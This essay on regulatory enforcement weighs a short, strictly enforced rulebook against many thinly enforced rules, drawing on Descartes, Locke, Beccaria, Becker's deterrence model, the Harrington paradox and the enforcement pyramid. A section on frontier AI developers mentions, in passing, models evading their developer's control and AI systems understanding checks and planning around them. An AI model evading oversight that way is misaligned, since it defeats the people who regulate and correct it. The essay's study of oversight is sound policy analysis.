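# Few Enforced Rules or Many Unenforced Rules in Regulating Powerful Technologies

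## The question and its basic terms

To regulate a hazardous technology, a legislature or an agency writes requirements for the firms that build or run it, and officials check whether the firms comply and penalise those that do not. Adopting a requirement costs the state fairly little, but checking compliance with it costs a good deal every year.

A regulator whose staff does not grow must choose between keeping its rulebook short and checking each rule often, or adding rules and checking each one less often. Advocates of the short rulebook usually sum up their case with the maxim that a few enforced rules are better than many unenforced ones.

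Suppose an agency oversees 100 firms and its inspectors can make 1,000 checks a year, each testing whether one firm meets one rule. With 10 rules, they can check every firm against every rule each year. With 200 rules, a full round takes 20,000 checks, so they test a given firm against a given rule about once in twenty years. If inspectors choose their checks at random and a check always exposes a lasting violation, the *detection probability* (the chance that a given violation comes to light in a given period) falls from 100% to 5% a year. It falls because the *rule stock* (all the rules in force in a field at a given time) has grown twentyfold while the *enforcement capacity* (the staff, money, expertise and legal powers available for checking compliance and punishing violations) has stayed the same, even though nobody has relaxed a standard or lowered a fine.

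Real agencies are more complicated than this. An inspector who is already on site can often check twenty rules in little more time than it takes to check one, and a sensible agency looks hardest at the rules whose violation would kill people. Accidents and informants also expose violations that inspectors weren't looking for. These factors reduce the drop in detection as rules are added. But as long as each extra rule takes some time to check and total inspection time is fixed, some rules will be checked less.

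### The maxim in Descartes, Locke and Beccaria

The preference for few laws, strictly kept, is much older than modern regulation. Descartes used it in *A Discourse on Method* (1637) to defend a decision about logic. The logic of his day had many precepts, and he could hardly separate the good ones from the harmful or superfluous ones, so he proposed to use only four rules and never break them. He supported this by comparison with the state. In John Veitch's English translation, "a multitude of laws often only hampers justice", and a state does best when it has few laws and "these are rigidly administered".

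Veitch's translation is rather loose. In Descartes's French, a multitude of laws often provides excuses for vices, presumably because a person with enough laws to choose from can usually find one to use as an excuse. The few good laws are also strictly *observed* by the people who live under them. Officials can administer a law rigidly, prosecuting every breach they find, while most people go on breaking it. Descartes gives no argument for the political claim in either wording. He treats it as something his reader already accepts, so the passage is better evidence that the thought was familiar than that it is true.

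John Locke argued against giving children too many rules in section 65 of *Some Thoughts Concerning Education* (1693). He had seen parents pile up so many rules that a child could not remember a tenth of them, let alone keep them, and then scold or beat the child for each breach. The children stopped listening, which Locke thought natural because no amount of attention could keep them out of trouble.

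Locke then describes a dilemma for the parent with a long list of rules. If the parent punishes every breach, punishment becomes frequent and familiar and, as Locke argued a few sections earlier, loses its influence. If the parent lets some breaches pass, the rules "grow contemptible" and the parent's authority becomes "cheap". Locke therefore advises, "Make but few laws, but see they be well observ'd when once made." In a passage that people quoting this tend to leave out, he adds that as the child grows, and once practice has settled one rule, the parent may add another. He sets no permanent limit on the number of rules, but recommends adding them no faster than the child forms the habit of keeping them.

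Locke's argument applies only partly to firms. A large company has lawyers to keep track of its rules, so the child's poor memory is a weak analogy. Locke's parent also sees the breach and decides whether to let it go, while a regulator with too few inspectors never learns of most breaches. Locke's claim that tolerated violations weaken the authority of whoever made the rule does seem to apply to firms. If he is right, an unenforced rule also weakens the regulator's enforced rules. That is an empirical claim, and Locke supports it only with what he had seen in families.

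In *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764), the Milanese jurist Cesare Beccaria held that "Crimes are more effectually prevented by the certainty than the severity of punishment." He argued that a small but certain penalty makes a stronger impression than a terrible one that the offender hopes to escape, because people dread even a slight evil when it is inevitable, while the hope of escaping a greater one drives out their fear of it. Seeing others go unpunished strengthens that hope. He added that a penalty is large enough once its harm to the offender, taking into account the certainty of punishment, exceeds the gain expected from the crime, and that any further severity is superfluous.

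Beccaria discussed how many laws there should be only in a later chapter, and his reasoning differed from Locke's. He wrote that forbidding many harmless actions creates new crimes without preventing the old ones. For every motive to commit a real crime, he argued, there are a thousand to do the harmless things that bad laws call crimes, so a legislator who adds to the list of offences will get more offending. He wanted laws that were "clear and simple", with the whole force of the nation behind them. His objection is to rules that forbid harmless actions, so it doesn't apply to a long list of rules that each prevent a real harm.

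### Two variables, four cases

The maxim combines two matters that Beccaria treats in separate chapters. One is the number of rules, and the other is how reliably officials enforce them, meaning how likely they are to find a violation and how likely they are to act once they find it. Each can vary without the other, which gives four combinations.

| | Reliable enforcement | Unreliable enforcement |
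|---|---|---|
| **Few rules** | A motorway with one speed limit and cameras along its whole length | The same motorway and the same limit, with no cameras and hardly any patrols |
| **Many rules** | Nuclear power in the United States, where an operator has to follow detailed regulations and guidelines to obtain a licence | Locke's overburdened household, if the parents let most breaches pass |

The nuclear example comes from Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues' *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a study of how specific the requirements on AI companies should be. It is classified as it is because nuclear plants need a licence. An operator that cannot satisfy the regulator cannot lawfully run the plant, so the checking does not depend on an inspector happening to visit. This does not mean that the regulator has always done the checking well.

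Someone who argues from the maxim compares the camera-lined motorway with the overburdened household. The motorway does better, but the two differ in both the number of rules and how well they are enforced, so the comparison cannot show whether having fewer rules helped. To test that, we have to compare the motorway with the nuclear plant, which also enforces its rules but has many of them. The short list has no obvious advantage there, because a reactor can fail in many ways and one well-enforced rule would leave nearly all of them uncovered.

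The motorway without cameras matters for a more practical reason, which is that shortening a rulebook does not by itself make anyone enforce what remains. If a government cites Descartes to repeal half of an agency's rules but dismisses half of its inspectors in the same budget, each surviving rule will get roughly the attention it got before. The maxim supports repeal only where inspectors spend the hours saved on checking the remaining rules.

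The maxim is a claim about a trade-off that holds only under certain conditions. The trade-off is strictest when capacity is fixed and every rule takes about the same resources to check, as in the invented agency with its 1,000 checks. Cameras ease it by reducing the resources each check requires, and a licence eases it by making the operator show that it complies before it may start. More money also helps, if a legislature will provide it. Where none of these is available, a regulator faces something close to the choice the maxim describes, but it should still ask what the rules it cannot enforce might achieve before removing them.

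### Rules, principles and credibility

A *rule* is a requirement specific enough that an inspector can say whether a firm met it. A *principle* is a broad requirement, such as "take reasonable care", and officials and firms decide case by case what it means. Schuett and his co-authors give the example of driving, where a limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle. Rules can be very detailed; another of their examples, the American manual on biological laboratories, even specifies where to place the handwashing sinks.

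In practice, there is no sharp line between rules and principles. One rule that Schuett and colleagues suggest for AI requires a developer to evaluate a system for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. An inspector can easily establish that an evaluation took place, but must use judgement to decide whether it was a good one, so the requirement is like a principle in that respect. Elsewhere they give a more specific version, which names the protocol that the evaluation has to follow. This version is easier to check but will go out of date sooner.

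The same study describes the general trade-off between specific rules and principles. Specific rules give firms more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that does not yet know which conduct would serve its purpose, but they cost more to enforce. The length of a rulebook is therefore a poor measure of a regulator's workload. An agency that replaced 200 rules with a single duty of reasonable care could need more staff, and more expert staff, because every case would require arguing about what was reasonable. "Few rules" can mean few things to check or a short rulebook, but only having fewer things to check saves inspectors time.

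*Enforcement credibility* is the extent to which regulated firms believe that a violation will be found and punished. It differs from detection probability, which is the actual chance of discovery, and from capacity, which is the powers and resources available to the agency. The three usually move together but can diverge. An agency may have ample legal powers and no credibility because everyone knows that it does not use them. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the control of advanced AI, describes a supervisory power held and never used as the most familiar failure in banking. Credibility can also exceed what capacity would justify for a while, for example after one well-publicised prosecution. Locke's "cheap" authority is a loss of credibility. The same loss would undo an enforcement pyramid, in which a regulator starts with persuasion and moves to harsher sanctions only if the firm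 refuses to cooperate, because firms that expect no sanctions can treat the persuasion as mere advice.

### Frontier AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers commonly define the frontier by computing power. California's *SB 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenues above $500 million. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) instead defines the frontier by what models can do, without a fixed threshold, which follows the technology more closely but makes it harder for a company to know in advance whether it is covered. The California statute is concerned with single incidents in which a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than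 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The model could do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. New York's RAISE Act uses the same casualty and damage figures, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that most developers' safety frameworks, their published accounts of how they assess and limit severe risks, concentrate on similar dangers. The choice between few rules and many arises here because lawmakers are writing requirements while there is still little capacity to enforce them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted eleven jurisdictions with a public body that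 evaluates AI models, and only the European Union's AI Office could act on what it found. The other ten bodies have no enforcement power, so reducing the number of rules would not make their enforcement reliable. Slow or patchy checking may also be more dangerous for advanced AI than for the industries regulators have experience with. *Who Can Say No?* points out that older forms of oversight developed around slower technologies, inside one country's borders, where people could mostly undo the damage, and that an advanced AI system may be able to understand a check and plan around it.

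## How inspections and penalties deter under a fixed budget

How much checking a rule needs depends on what firms do when they think a check is unlikely. Economists who study this usually start from a model in Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted 1974). Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects more utility from it than from using his time and resources in other ways. He meant this to cover tax evasion, white-collar crime and traffic violations as well as burglary and murder. In this model, offenders have much the same motives as everyone else but face different benefits and costs.

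Heyes (1998), in *Making Things Stick*, applies the model to firms under environmental regulation. Suppose that obeying a rule costs a firm *c*, that the regulator detects and punishes a violation with probability *p*, and that the penalty is *F*. A firm that wants only profit and is indifferent to risk will comply if and only if

*c* ≤ *p* × *F*

The product on the right is the *expected penalty*, the chance that the regulator detects and punishes the violation multiplied by the size of the penalty. A 10% chance of a $3m fine is an expected penalty of $300,000, so the firm would spend up to $300,000 on complying. Real firms also worry about their reputation, and many managers would rather not break the law, so the condition describes only the compliance that comes from fear of the penalty.

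### Ten firms and twenty rules

Suppose an industry has ten firms and twenty rules. Each rule costs a firm $1m a year to obey, and the fine for breaking one is $5m. The regulator can make 30 checks a year. Each check covers one firm and one rule, and always detects a violation if there is one. There are 200 combinations of firm and rule, so a given violation has a 15% chance of being detected in a year. The expected penalty is therefore $0.75m, less than the $1m cost of complying, so no firm obeys any of the rules.

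If the regulator repeals ten of the rules, the same 30 checks cover 100 combinations. The detection probability doubles to 0.30, the expected penalty rises to $1.5m, and every firm obeys the ten remaining rules. The maxim is most persuasive in this case because the regulator gets this result without hiring anyone or raising any fine.

The legislature could also keep all twenty rules and get the firms to obey them by doubling the fine to $10m, which would again make the expected penalty $1.5m. Ten extra checks would work too, but only just, since 40 checks bring the expected penalty to exactly $1m.

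| Arrangement | Detection probability | Expected penalty | Rules that firms obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 rules, $5m fine, checks spread evenly | 0.15 | $0.75m | 0 |
| 10 rules, $5m fine | 0.30 | $1.5m | 10 |
| 20 rules, $10m fine, checks spread evenly | 0.15 | $1.5m | 20 |
| 20 rules, $5m fine, all checks on 10 of them | 0.30 for those ten, 0 for the others | $1.5m for those ten, 0 for the others | 10 |

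If every firm breaks every rule, 30 checks produce 30 fines, or $150m a year. Obeying all twenty rules would cost the industry $200m, so the firms pay the fines instead. Obeying ten rules costs only $100m, so they obey. In general, the maximum number of rules this regulator can sustain is the number of checks times the fine, divided by the number of firms times each firm's cost of obeying one rule. Here that comes to 15, so the regulator could have repealed five rules instead of ten.

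In the last row of the table, which matters most for the maxim, the regulator keeps all twenty rules but announces that it will spend every check on ten of them. Firms obey those ten and ignore the others, exactly as they would after a repeal. Compliance rises in both cases because the regulator concentrates its checks, and repeal is just one way of doing that. The model therefore supports focused enforcement but does not by itself support a short rulebook, because an unchecked rule in the model has no effect, good or bad. Anyone arguing for repeal has to add a further claim, such as Locke's that tolerated breaches bring the other rules into contempt, while anyone who wants to keep the unchecked rules has to show that they achieve something without inspections.

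The example also assumes that obeying a rule costs every firm the same. Heyes lets the costs vary, so the share of firms complying is the share whose costs fall below the expected penalty. Suppose the cost of obeying a rule is spread evenly between zero and $2m across all the combinations of firm and rule. With twenty rules and an expected penalty of $0.75m, firms comply in 37.5% of the 200 combinations, or 75 cases. With ten rules and an expected penalty of $1.5m, they comply in 75% of 100 combinations, so repeal does not increase the number of cases. The industry also pays twice as much to comply in the same number of cases, because the thinly spread checks had induced compliance only where it was cheap. The first example showed a large gain because every firm's cost was just above the expected penalty under the thinly spread checks.

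### Concentrating on some targets

*The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort* (Lando and Shavell, 2004) shows when concentrating enforcement deters more people than spreading it evenly. The paper is about groups of people rather than groups of rules, but the arithmetic is similar. In its example, a tax office has enough staff to audit 6% of returns. A false deduction gains a taxpayer $100 and the penalty is $1,000, so the expected penalty is $60 and everybody cheats. The office then announces that it will audit 12% of people whose surnames begin with A to M, and nobody else. Those people now face an expected penalty of $120 and stop cheating. People with surnames from N to Z keep cheating, as they did before, so the office loses nothing by not auditing them.

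The general result concerns the social benefit that each police officer produces. Let *b* be what a person gains from a violation, *f*(*b*) the distribution of those gains, *h* the harm from a violation and *s* the sanction. Enforcing the law with probability *p* deters everyone who gains less than *ps*. The benefit to society is the harm avoided minus the gains forgone:

*v*(*p*) = ∫ (*h* − *b*) *f*(*b*) d*b*, taken from 0 to *ps*

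The number of officers needed is proportional to *p*, so the benefit per officer is *v*(*p*)/*p*. Let *p*\* be the probability that maximizes this ratio. Lando and Shavell prove that a force too small to reach *p*\* everywhere should reach it for as many people as possible and leave the rest unpoliced. For example, if *p*\* is 30% and the force could manage only 15% across a whole city, it should police half the city at 30% and the other half not at all. A larger force should police everyone, though using two different intensities may still work better than using one.

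Even enforcement can deter more people than focused enforcement if small gains are the most common and larger ones increasingly rare, because a slight risk then deters many people. It can also do better when costs are unequal, as in the earlier example. Focusing also loses its advantage if the state can hire more officers at a constant cost, since a level of enforcement worth paying for in one district is then worth paying for in every identical district. Lando and Shavell think states can rarely hire this way in the short run, because officers need training and legislatures limit enforcement funding.

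Their result also requires that people know where enforcement is concentrated. If they don't, they will assume an average risk everywhere, and concentrated enforcement will have the same effect as even enforcement. This is why the regulator in the ten-firm example had to concentrate its effort openly. Firms may not respond to an announcement, though. Telle's *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* reports a small field experiment in Norway, which found that announcing more frequent audits had no effect on compliance, while an actual audit raised it substantially.

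Focusing enforcement on one group also requires that people can't easily move into the unwatched group. Hardly anyone will change their surname to avoid an audit, but drivers may switch to a highway without patrols. I think firms deciding which rules to break are more like the drivers, since a firm that can't discharge waste into a river while inspectors are watching may dump it on land. A regulator that focuses on some of its rules therefore has to consider which of the others firms would break instead.

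The analysis so far assumes that checking is the scarce resource. Kleiman and Kilmer (2009), in *The dynamics of deterrence*, consider what happens when punishment is scarce. Suppose the regulator of the ten firms learns of every violation, perhaps because firms have to report their own, but has enough lawyers for only 30 prosecutions a year. If there are 200 violations, each carries a 0.15 chance of prosecution and an expected penalty of $0.75m, so the firms keep violating. If there are 100, the chance is 0.30 and the expected penalty is $1.5m, so violators do better to stop. As some stop, the risk to the others rises. The tipping point is 150 violations. With the same rules, fine and staff, violation persists if the number starts above 150, and compliance takes hold and lasts if it starts below.

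In a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), Kleiman argued that extra capacity can reduce both violations and the amount of punishment an agency hands out. Even a temporary increase can have a lasting effect if it moves the system past the tipping point. An agency that can't get more capacity can use what he called dynamic concentration, focusing on a subset of offenders until they comply and then using the freed capacity on the others.

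In the example, the regulator would announce that it will prosecute five of the ten firms first. Those firms have 100 violations, so they face an expected penalty of $1.5m per violation and comply. The regulator can then use its 30 prosecutions against the other five firms, while promising to give priority to any relapse in the first group. All ten firms end up obeying all twenty rules. Concentrating inspections did not achieve this, because inspectors have to keep visiting compliant firms to know that they comply, while prosecutors can move on once firms comply.

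This works only on violators who respond to the threat. A firm that would rather pay the fine, or cannot afford to comply, would tie up the prosecutors indefinitely. In *When Brute Force Fails*, an earlier report for the US Department of Justice, Kleiman recommended concentrating enforcement by offence, by offender, and by time and place, and communicating the threats directly. Concentrating by offence comes closest to choosing which rules to enforce, but the other methods let a regulator focus without permanently giving up on enforcing any rule.

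### Stricter standards can lower compliance

A regulator also chooses how demanding each rule is. In 1979 the economists W. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser argued that a stricter standard can lower compliance when enforcement is incomplete. Jones (1989), in *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited*, summarises their advice as saying that an agency without the resources to secure full compliance should in most circumstances set a less stringent standard than it would with those resources.

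This follows from Becker's condition. Suppose the expected penalty for breaking an emissions rule is $1.5m, however large the breach. The rule requires each of ten firms to cut 50 tonnes of pollution at a cost of $1m, so all of them comply and together they cut 500 tonnes. The regulator then tightens the requirement to 80 tonnes, which raises the cost above $1.5m for six firms. Those six now do better to violate, and since a larger breach carries no larger penalty, they have no reason to cut anything. The other four cut 80 tonnes each, or 320 in total, so the stricter rule leaves more pollution than the lenient one.

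Jones showed that the advice depends on the shape of the penalty. Heyes explains that if the expected penalty grows with the size of the violation, a firm that has decided to violate keeps cutting its emissions until cutting another tonne would cost more than it would save in expected penalties. How fast the penalty rises therefore matters more to that firm than its total size. If each excess tonne adds the same amount to the penalty, a tighter limit increases the violator's fines but leaves its emissions unchanged. If each excess tonne adds more than the last, a tighter limit makes even a violator cut more.

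The case for modest standards is therefore strongest where the fine is flat. A legislature that cannot give its regulator more inspectors may still be able to change the schedule of fines, and should consider doing so before weakening the standard. *Setting Standards for Credible Compliance and Law Enforcement* finds that where the law fixes the penalty, choosing the level of the standard can effectively substitute for choosing the fine.

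### Checking many rules in one visit

Adding rules to the ten-firm industry diluted enforcement because each check covered only one rule. *Specific Versus General Enforcement of Law* (Shavell, 1991) distinguishes enforcement effort that can catch only one type of violation from effort that can catch any of several types, such as a police officer's foot patrol. Much of an inspector's work on site can also catch several types of violation.

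Suppose that a visit covering all twenty rules takes as long as three single checks. The regulator can then visit each of the ten firms once a year and find every lasting violation. The expected penalty is the full $5m, so the firms obey all twenty rules. Adding a twenty-first rule or cutting the list in half would change the length of a visit only a little, so the trade-off behind the maxim nearly disappears.

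How many rules an inspector can check in one visit depends on whether they concern lasting conditions or brief acts. *A dissolving paradox* (Nyborg and Telle, 2004) describes Norwegian pollution inspectors who can spend several days at a plant, interview any employee and examine the books and equipment. A manager would find it hard to hide neglected maintenance or a missing audit system, even if inspectors come only every other year. But such visits will almost never catch someone who pours hazardous liquid into a river for five minutes each month and leaves no trace. So a regulator can add rules about lasting conditions at little cost, but needs another way to detect violations of rules about brief acts. In Norway the inspected firm also pays for the visit, up to about €25,000, which further eases the regulator's budget constraint.

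### Certainty and severity

In Becker's condition, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling the fine. Detection takes police and court time, while a fine only transfers money and costs society almost nothing. Becker concluded that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to cut the chance of punishment almost to zero and raise the fine to match. In the ten-firm industry, one check a year would be enough to enforce all twenty rules if the fine were $200m.

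Heyes argues that legislatures and courts resist ruinous fines partly because monitoring is sometimes wrong, so some of these fines will fall on firms that complied. Many firms also couldn't pay them, and a firm that will go bankrupt for a small breach has little reason to avoid a large one. Shavell's distinction provides another argument against such fines. If the same effort detects violations of many kinds, extreme penalties are best only for the most harmful acts, and penalties for lesser acts should rise with the harm.

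Beccaria thought that certainty deters more than severity, and the evidence on crime mostly supports him. Nagin, in *Deterrence* (2017), refines the claim by arguing that the certainty of *apprehension* is what deters, more than the severity of whatever follows. He relies on five studies of imprisonment that he considers convincing:

- In California, people with two "strikes", who faced 25 years or more for a third, had arrest rates about 20% lower than comparable people with one.
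- In Richmond, Virginia, much longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect.
- In Florida, offending did not fall measurably at 18, the age at which adult penalties begin to apply.
- In a national survey, young men thought that they were more likely to go to jail for car theft once they reached the age of adult responsibility, but there was no convincing evidence that they offended less.
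- In a randomised trial on unpaid court fines, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail gave people a powerful incentive to pay.

Nagin infers that making a short sentence longer can deter, but adding years to a long one does little. He also points out that the certainty of being caught deters only if something unpleasant follows, though it need not be drastic. Part of his explanation is that an arrest brings censure from friends and family and a loss of social standing, whatever the sentence. In Becker's model, by contrast, offenders respond more to certainty than to severity only if they like taking risks.

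Newer work complicates the ranking without overturning it. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, stresses that people respond to their perceived risk of getting caught, which may differ from the actual risk. *Getting Deterrence Right* (2025), on Cambridge University Press's blog, objects that the vast majority of deterrence research misses how certainty, severity and speed interact. The objection seems fair, since even the simple model multiplies certainty by severity, so neither deters anyone if the other is zero.

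It is less clear how far these findings apply to firms. Nagin's evidence concerns prisons and policing, and in most of his studies a more severe penalty means a much longer sentence. Fines on firms are often smaller than the cost of complying, and in that range even Nagin's argument about diminishing returns implies that raising them should help. A company is also more likely than a young car thief to have somebody calculate the odds, so it should respond more as Becker's model predicts. However, bad publicity may deter a firm somewhat as censure deters a person, and a finding of violation can bring bad publicity even if the fine is trivial.

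There is some direct evidence on firms. *Effects of inspections on plants' regulatory and environmental performance* (Telle, 2004) found that Norwegian plants were less likely to violate the rules when inspection was more likely, but it did not find a matching improvement in emissions. In the United States, *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) found that an additional fine for water pollution cut the violation rate across a state by about two-thirds in the following year. Other plants responded almost as strongly as the fined plant, which the paper attributes to the regulator's enhanced reputation. This fits the idea of enforcement credibility, but it doesn't separate certainty from severity, because other firms learn from a fine both that the regulator finds violations and that it punishes them. I think that regulators of firms should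 try to make punishment likely, but that the crime research is not a good reason to leave very low fines unchanged.

### The Harrington paradox

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington wrote that American regulators in the late 1970s and early 1980s inspected most sources of pollution infrequently and rarely imposed penalties even when they discovered violations. Yet the sources were "thought to be in compliance a large part of the time". Economists came to call this the Harrington paradox, because Becker's condition alone would predict that firms facing rare inspections and trivial fines violate freely.

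Harrington's own answer was that regulators could treat firms according to their records. When the law caps fines at a level too low to deter violations, the regulator can put firms with good records in a group it inspects lightly and move any firm it catches violating into a second group, which faces frequent inspections and higher fines. A firm can return to the first group by passing an inspection. *State-Dependent Enforcement to Foster the Adoption of New Technologies* explains that a violation then brings closer scrutiny in future as well as an immediate fine.

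Suppose complying costs $1m a year, and a firm in the strict group has a 40% chance of an inspection and faces a $2m fine. The expected penalty is $0.8m, so under Becker's condition the firm would violate. But if inspectors find the firm complying, it returns to the lenient group. If the firm values that return at $0.5m or more, a 40% chance of it adds at least $0.2m to the benefit of complying, which covers the rest of the cost. The firm may well value it that highly, since in the lenient group it could avoid the $1m annual cost until the regulator next caught it. Harrington's scheme therefore produces a good deal of compliance with few fines, although firms in the lenient group may still violate. It resembles the escalation after cheating in an enforcement pyramid, but relies only on self-interest.

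Other economists have questioned this explanation. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) showed that the result depends heavily on the assumption that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows their costs. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested the two-group scheme in a laboratory and found that participants' compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts. *Regulatory dealing* (Heyes and Rickman, 1999) offered a different explanation, in which the agency tolerates violations in some areas in exchange for greater compliance in others.

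There may never have been much of a paradox to explain. Nyborg and Telle note that the main source for Harrington's claims contained evidence of widespread violations, and that later papers often cited only Harrington or his sources. High compliance is also a paradox only if complying costs firms more than the expected penalty, and reliable figures on firms' costs are hard to get. Heyes adds that official compliance rates usually count firms as compliant unless a violation has been established. Fewer inspections can therefore raise the published rate. He cites a 1979 study by Congress's audit office, which found that only 3% of the pollution sources the Environmental Protection Agency had listed as meeting air standards actually met them.

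Norwegian data from 1992 to 2002 at first seem to fit the paradox. Nyborg and Telle report that firms were inspected less than once a year and seldom fined, yet serious violations seemed relatively rare. Plants that had to report their own pollution annually were inspected every 27 months on average, and inspectors considered prosecution after only about 3% of inspections.

The details are much closer to what Becker's model predicts. From 1997 on, inspectors found at least one violation in about 79% of inspections, and a major one in 12%. Most violations were minor, and the authority usually responded to these with a warning letter and a request for proof of correction. Firms that ignored the warnings faced a credible threat of prosecution, and nearly every firm the authority formally accused received a criminal penalty. Serious violations rarely lasted: 76% of firms that received one of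 the two worst ratings received one of the two best at the next inspection, and inspectors considered prosecuting only one firm twice in a row.

The authority also scrutinized poor performers more closely, as Harrington had recommended. In the highest-risk class, an inspector's request for closer attention cut the expected wait for the next inspection from 493 days to 252. The authority concentrated its threats on serious and persistent violations but kept every permit condition in force. Firms generally corrected the serious violations, while minor ones remained common.

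## How the enforcement pyramid works

The Norwegian authority answered most violations with a warning letter and saved prosecution for firms that ignored it. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, built a general theory around this kind of practice. Under *responsive regulation*, a regulator tries persuasion first and escalates only if the firm does not cooperate. They argue for this policy from two very different pictures of the firm. In one, the firm cares only about money.

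Their theory suggests a way to keep many rules without punishing most breaches. They argue that persuasion is cheap and punishment expensive, and that a mining inspectorate that prefers to punish will spend more time in court than in mines. A regulator that can persuade most firms to comply can use its lawyers on the rest. The theory is less helpful for finding violations, which the regulator still has to do.

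### Scholz's repeated game

In 1984 the political scientist John Scholz modelled regulation as a *prisoner's dilemma*. In this game each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. His example is a factory that emits sulphur:

| | Agency overlooks technical breaches | Agency insists on the letter of the rules |
|---|---|---|
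| **Firm cuts pollution in good faith** | 100 tons removed, firm pays $2m | 125 tons removed, firm pays $4m |
| **Firm evades** | 50 tons removed, firm pays $1m | 75 tons removed, firm pays $3m |

The firm saves $1m by evading whether or not the agency is strict, and strict enforcement removes another 25 tons whether or not the firm evades. If they meet only once, the firm therefore evades, the agency is strict, and 75 tons are removed for $3m. Cooperation would remove 100 tons for $2m, because a firm with some latitude can find a cheaper way to cut sulphur than the rules prescribe. It has no reason to look for one if it expects the agency to demand the prescribed equipment as well.

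Cooperation can last if the two keep meeting and don't know which meeting will be the last. Scholz recommended that the agency play *tit-for-tat*, which means cooperating until the other side cheats, then punishing, then forgiving once it cooperates again. Robert Axelrod, another political scientist, had worked out when this strategy keeps the other side honest. Let *T* be the payoff from cheating a cooperative opponent (the temptation), *R* the reward for mutual cooperation, *P* the payoff when both cheat, and *S* the "sucker's" payoff from cooperating with an opponent who doesn't. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. A firm facing tit-for-tat does best to keep cooperating if

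δ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*) and δ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*R* − *S*)

The first condition makes cooperation at least as good for the firm as cheating in every round, where it would get *T* once and *P* in each later round. The second covers a firm that cheats in one round and accepts punishment in the next to be forgiven. That firm gains *T* − *R* in the first of those rounds and loses *R* − *S* in the second, with the loss weighted by δ.

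With the usual textbook payoffs (*T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1, *S* = 0), the first condition requires a discount factor of at least one half and the second at least two thirds. Both conditions must hold, so the firm has to value the next round at least two thirds as much as this one. For Scholz's factory, the minimum discount factor is one half under both conditions.

The discount factor combines ordinary impatience with the chance that there will be another round. Suppose a firm values next year's money at 90% of this year's. If it deals with the regulator every year, its discount factor is 0.9 and it cooperates. If it sees an inspector only every four years, the factor is 0.9 to the fourth power, or about 0.66, which is just too low for it to cooperate. So the strategy only partly solves the problem of thinly spread inspectors, because firms give future punishment less weight when visits are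 rare.

### Firms with mixed motives

The other picture of the firm came from Braithwaite's fieldwork. He had interviewed executives and watched inspections in the pharmaceutical, coal and nursing-home industries, and the people he met insisted that they cared about the law, their professional duties and their reputations as well as profits. He did not always believe them, but he saw nursing homes agree to costly changes in places where inspectors never prosecuted anyone. When he asked managers why, they said it was the law, or the inspector had convinced them it was best for the residents.

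Braithwaite and Ayres concluded that most business people are "bundles of contradictory commitments" and that the regulator's manner affects which commitment they act on. They imagine a taxpayer called Smith who has honestly misread the rules and claimed too large a deduction. If the auditor treats him as a cheat and threatens him, Smith resists. If the auditor assumes he made a mistake, Smith is more likely to apologise and pay. A regulator that always punishes therefore loses the goodwill of people like Smith, while one that always persuades gives the unscrupulous no reason to comply. Tit-for-tat avoids both errors, and the regulator does not need to know in advance which kind of firm it is dealing with.

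Chester Bowles, an official of the US Office of Price Administration during the Second World War, estimated this mixture. He thought that 20% of firms would comply unconditionally with any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would probably comply, but only if the threat of punishing the dishonest 5% was credible. On these figures, 95% of firms would comply if the threat were credible and perhaps only 20% if it were not, which is why credible enforcement matters so much in the theory. But the figures are weak evidence for the theory, because they are one official's impression, published in 1971, of wartime price controls, when patriotism may well have increased compliance.

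Ayres and Braithwaite also draw on psychology, where more than 50 studies had found that rewards, surveillance and deadlines can weaken later motivation when people feel controlled by them. Ayres and Braithwaite infer that a regulator should use the mildest pressure that works, and that firms should know about the heavier sanctions without inspectors repeatedly mentioning them. Much of this research was on children and college students, so it is weaker evidence about companies than Braithwaite's own interviews.

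### The two pyramids

Simple tit-for-tat gives the regulator two moves, to cooperate or to punish. The *enforcement pyramid* replaces the single punishment with a series of steps. In the book's main example, the regulator begins with persuasion and moves up one step each time the firm fails to comply, from a warning letter to a civil fine, criminal prosecution, temporary suspension of the firm's licence and permanent loss of the licence. The width of each layer represents its share of enforcement activity, and the base is widest because nearly all enforcement happens there. If the firm starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

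The steps also appeal to different motives. Persuasion works on managers who want to do the right thing, and fines work on those who calculate whether compliance is worth it. Taking away the licence to operate stops a firm that responds to neither.

The other pyramid consists of regulatory strategies for a whole industry. At its base, the government agrees on a goal with the industry and leaves firms to regulate themselves. If they abuse this freedom, the government moves to *enforced self-regulation*, in which each firm writes its own rules and the government approves them and punishes breaches. The next level is ordinary government regulation, in which officials decide whether to punish a breach. The top level is the same except that punishment is automatic. A trade association that fears stricter regulation has a reason to discipline members whose conduct might provoke it.

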